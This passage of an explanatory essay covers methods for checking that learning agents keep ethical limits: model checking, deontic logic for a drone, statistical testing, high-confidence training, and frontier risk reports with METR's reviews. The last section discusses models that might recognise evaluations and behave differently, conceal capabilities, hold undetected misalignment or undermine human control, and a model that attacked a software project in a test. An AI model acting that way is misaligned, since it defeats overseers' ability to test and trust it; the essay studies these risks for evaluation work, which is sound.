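4. It compares the depot's value with the limit. Since 0.2 is more than 0.05, the policy fails.

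The look-ahead shield used a similar calculation, which assumed that the robot would choose the least risky action from then on. Here the robot follows its policy, so the result describes this robot rather than the most careful one possible.

More detailed rules need larger models. Suppose the limit is at most one violation in a day of ten deliveries. The model must then record which delivery the robot is on and whether it has had no violations, one or more than one, which makes up to 30 copies of every place on the map. The courier that always takes the alley has about a 62% probability of breaking this limit. Fleets need far larger models. If each of fifty couriers can be in any of 100 places, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, too many for any computer to list.

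This growth is the main obstacle to checking whole runs. Approximations help, but their errors accumulate with each step the checker looks ahead. Marzari and colleagues note that many serious failures are improbable events in long runs, and that worst-case methods tend either to miss such events or to overestimate them greatly. They also found no standard benchmarks for comparing methods of this kind. When a model is too large to check fully, its builder can use falsification, which searches for a run that breaks the rule without trying to cover every run. Falsification often finds faults, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the agent always follows the rule.

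### Duties and what to do after breaking them

Temporal logic describes what an agent does. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) argue that a designer also needs to express what it should do, and they propose a deontic logic based on expected utility. In this logic, an agent ought to ensure something if every policy with the highest expected return guarantees it.

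The main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds. The drone moves on a small grid, gaining 10 points at the hospital and losing 1 point in every other cell. Each move succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the wind pushes the drone in another direction. The short route crosses a playground, which the drone should avoid with a probability of at least 0.75.

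To check such a duty, their program calculates the best policy from the model by value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every state until the values settle. It then deletes the actions this policy doesn't take and passes the rest of the model to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. On a model of a pole balancing on a cart, with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions, each check they list took 21 to 25 seconds.

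In this logic, "ought" describes what the agent's best policy always does. With a reward for delivery alone, that policy crosses the playground, so the courier ought to cross it. With a penalty of 6 per violation, the courier ought to take the road and also pass any shops that happen to be on it. A resident would not call crossing the playground or passing the shops a moral duty. The check is still useful if the builder reads the result as a fact about the reward. The residents supply the norm, and the program determines whether an agent that maximises the reward would comply with it.

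This check does not show whether a particular trained agent complies, because training may not reach the best policy. To test that agent, the builder can skip value iteration and give the model checker the agent's own actions. The check then becomes an ordinary check of whole runs again.

The treatment of contrary-to-duty obligations is the most valuable part for someone building an ethical agent. A good policy rarely breaks its primary duty, so ordinary tests hardly ever show what it would do after breaking it. In one version of the drone's task, the drone ought to reach a checkpoint at its next step with a probability of at least 0.7. If it ends up further north instead, towards the playground, it ought to return to its starting cell with a probability of at least 0.6. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas force the drone north in the model and check the second duty from there.

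The courier with a single penalty of 6 for entering the playground could easily fail this kind of test. If it starts inside in the model, it will cross the playground when that is the quickest way to the customer, instead of leaving by the nearest gate. The builder then knows, before the real robot ever enters the playground, that it also needs a penalty for staying there.

When a policy fails, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas change it without changing the reward. They calculate which changes to the policy's action probabilities would most increase the chance of fulfilling the duty, and which would most increase the expected return. They tried three ways of using these calculations on the drone. Under its original policy, the drone had an expected return of 142 and almost always crossed the playground.

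- Mixing the original policy with the safest one gave nothing better than the safest policy itself, because halfway mixtures scored worse than both ends.
- Following the average of the two directions made the drone avoid the playground almost every time, with a return slightly below 110.
- Alternating worked best by their criterion. The program improves the chance of compliance whenever it is below 0.75 and improves the return otherwise. The return rose to almost 120, while the chance of compliance hovered around 0.75.

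The last 10 points come largely from letting the agent cross the playground on one flight in four. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas chose the threshold of 0.75 for the experiment and say that a real one should come from a risk analysis. Few people would choose 0.75 with biohazardous cargo above children, and the model allows a threshold as high as 0.998. A policy that hovers around its threshold may be just below it when the program stops, so the builder should check the final policy again.

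A further experiment with the drone shows that an exception can be of little use if the agent can't remember meeting its condition. The drone was allowed to cross the playground if it had visited a checkpoint where staff inspect its cargo. Policies that used this exception had an expected return below 40, because the drone's actions depended only on its position. It could not act differently after the inspection, so it could not go on to take the short cut. Adding "inspected" to the state would solve this but would double the number of states.

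They also measured what an agent learns behind a shield. In 24 random grid worlds, agents had to avoid valuable coins with a probability above 0.75, and a shield blocked actions that would break this duty during training. Agents that pursued only the return never learnt to avoid the coins, and without the shield their average chance of compliance would have been below 0.2. This is good evidence for the worry that a shield leaves the agent's aims unchanged. Agents trained with the alternating method came much closer to 0.75 but on average levelled off below it, so it would be premature to remove their shield to save computing power, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest.

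### How many clean episodes are enough

The methods so far need a model or access to the network. Statistical testing needs neither. If an agent commits a violation in a fraction p of episodes, the probability that n independent episodes are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

So after n clean episodes, the builder can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 3/n. The last column assumes a fleet of fifty couriers, each making ten deliveries a day.

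| Highest acceptable violation rate | Clean deliveries needed | Time for the fleet to make them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | Less than a day |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6 days |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 60 days |
| One in a million | 3 million | 16 years |

At a rate of 0.1%, this fleet would still commit a violation every two days. If the test turns up one violation, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the builder needs about 4,700 deliveries instead of 3,000 to support the same 0.1% limit. The builder should settle the number of deliveries in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they keep testing until the figures look good.

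The same applies to retraining. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 clean deliveries. If the builder trains ten such agents in turn and tests each, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, even though all ten have the same true rate.

The episodes must also be independent and resemble those the agent will meet in use. If the alley stays blocked or open for a whole day, ten trips that day provide little more information than one. Rare situations need their own tests. If one parcel in 1,000 holds emergency medicine, 3,000 deliveries will test how the robot handles the exception only about three times.

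### Building the test into the learning algorithm

In 2019, Thomas and colleagues proposed making such a test part of training. The designer states a limit on undesirable behaviour and a confidence level, and the algorithm returns a policy only if there is enough evidence that it meets the limit. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), which presents the same approach, writes the requirement as

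Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data, a(D) is the policy that the algorithm a produces from it, and g measures how far this policy exceeds the limit. The accepted probability of error is δ (delta), which is 0.05 for 95% confidence.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the approach to language models. The algorithm divides the data into two parts, using one to choose a promising candidate and the other to calculate an upper limit on the candidate's undesirable behaviour. If this limit is acceptable, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The two parts must be separate because a candidate usually looks better on the data that helped select it.

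As an example, suppose the courier may wake a resident on at most 25% of deliveries. The test data contain 100 deliveries by the candidate, and it woke someone on 20 of them. A standard upper limit, valid whatever the distribution of the data, is

observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here that is 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.32. The algorithm returns "No Solution Found", although the true rate may well be 20%. With the same observed rate, it would need 600 test deliveries to accept the candidate. Under this method, a lack of evidence is a reason not to use the robot, as it should be for an ethical limit. Training with a fixed penalty weight, by contrast, always produces some policy.

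The 95% applies to all runs, including those that end without a solution. If every candidate policy is bad, up to one run in 20 may still return a policy, and every policy the builder receives will be bad. A builder who reruns the algorithm until it returns a policy has the same problem as the one who tests ten couriers in turn.

The algorithm must also choose the policy itself. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that this approach cannot regulate a policy that another algorithm has already trained. A company that buys a trained courier could run the final test on it, but would have no procedure for making it pass if it failed. The guarantee covers only what g measures. For a language model, g depends on a judge to identify unsafe answers, and the two judges that Peng and colleagues used gave very different rates of unsafe answers for the same model.

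### What a proof leaves open

All four procedures can return a correct result without showing that the agent will behave ethically, because the stated property may differ from the ethical requirement, the model may differ from the world, or the agent's labels may be false.

The courier that carries a box of medicine on every trip satisfies □ (playground ⇒ medicine) at every step of every possible run. A model checker would correctly confirm this, but the property is faulty because the courier can satisfy it without making the children any safer. A builder could check a second property, for instance that the courier crosses only when the medicine is for the customer on that trip, but someone first has to think of it. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* states that its framework does not deal with undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. Showing the residents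 the property in plain words, along with two or three runs that satisfy it, is an easy way to discover what is missing.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse delivery agent that learns mainly in the central corridor, then discovers a short cut with a high reward. Its model wrongly predicts that the short cut is safe, because the agent has hardly been there and has never met the forklifts that use it. The route could therefore be proved safe under this model despite the forklifts. Delgrange observes that methods combining learning with verification usually assume an accurate model of the dangers or fully known dynamics, or work only in small tasks.

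One partial remedy is to check a range of models. If the alley was blocked on 10 of the last 50 days, the best estimate is 20%, but the formula for the upper limit gives 37%, so the builder should check the policy at 37% too. The road passes at any value, though its proof still assumes that the road has no playground of its own. Safe policy improvement applies the same idea to learning by keeping every model that is consistent with the data and accepting a new policy only if it is an improvement in all of them. Delgrange reports that the existing methods need a lot of data and do not extend to general tasks.

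Delgrange goes further and proposes that verification continue for as long as the agent learns. The verifier would mark the unfamiliar short cut as uncertified until there was enough data about it. This is a research proposal, and no finished system implements it yet. Delgrange's criticism of the usual practice of training first and verifying afterwards is convincing for agents that keep learning, because each update produces a policy that the old proof does not cover. A courier that has stopped learning needs a new check only when its policy or surroundings change.

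Even with a perfect model, a guarantee can fail if the labels are false. The proof about the obstacle assumed that x would be between 0.7 and 1 whenever something was straight ahead. If low sun makes the sensor report 0.5, the robot drives forward, and the proof is still valid because it didn't cover that reading. Errors in perception also caused most of the law-abiding robot arm's violations. With cameras, the builder may be unable to state the range of inputs that a proof should cover. Nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a child, so proofs about vision generally cover small changes to particular images. The builder has to test whether the network recognises a child in an unusual costume.

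### Frontier language-model agents

The first three procedures are not feasible for the most capable language models. Marzari and colleagues list transformers, the type of network behind these models, among the open problems. A transformer's internal operations do not break down into the linear pieces that many verifiers rely on, and its outputs depend on a history of varying length. There is also no agreed model of the environment when an agent can write any message or run any command.

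Statistical testing remains possible, but its assumptions are doubtful. A clean record in 3,000 tests is weak evidence of how the agent will behave in real use if it can recognise a test and acts differently in it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on them.

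Developers instead publish long written arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers several models, including Mythos 5, which attacked a real software project in the UK institute's test. Its section on misalignment rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they conceal. The third is that they are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Four arguments support the third claim, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training process itself and an assessment of the models' alignment. Two of the four support only the weaker conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

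Several modest arguments can make a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned before testing, an aligned model passes every test, and a misaligned one has a 30% chance of passing each of two tests. If the tests are independent, passing both lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2%. If any misaligned model that passes one test also passes the other, the chance falls only to about 7%. A model that recognises evaluations could link the tests in this way, and Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

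In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment in high-stakes settings (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they had the impression that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

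Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. The reviewers therefore judged whether the company's evidence supported its conclusion, and did not test the models themselves. The internal report was the right document for that purpose, and the finding that it did not support the conclusion well enough is hard to dismiss. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change.

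An agent that is safe because its capabilities are limited stays safe only while those limits hold. A delivery robot that cannot mount the kerb around a playground is harmless there until someone fits larger wheels, and tests of the old robot provide little evidence about the new one's choices. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, notes that the company's own rating of the risk from misalignment has already risen from "very low" to "low". An argument that relies on a safeguard also needs evidence that the safeguard was switched on. The post mentions, from the report's section on chemical and biological weapons, a gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months.

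Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for a second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research. If so, the capability limits that the first review relied on for its best guess may not hold for long.

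Developers who build on such a model can still verify the ordinary software around it. For example, nobody can prove that an agent with access to a company's accounts will never request an improper payment, but the payment program can reject any transfer above a fixed amount or to an unknown recipient, and that program is small enough to check completely. These limits hold whatever the model outputs, provided that it has no other way to move money and no permission to change the program.
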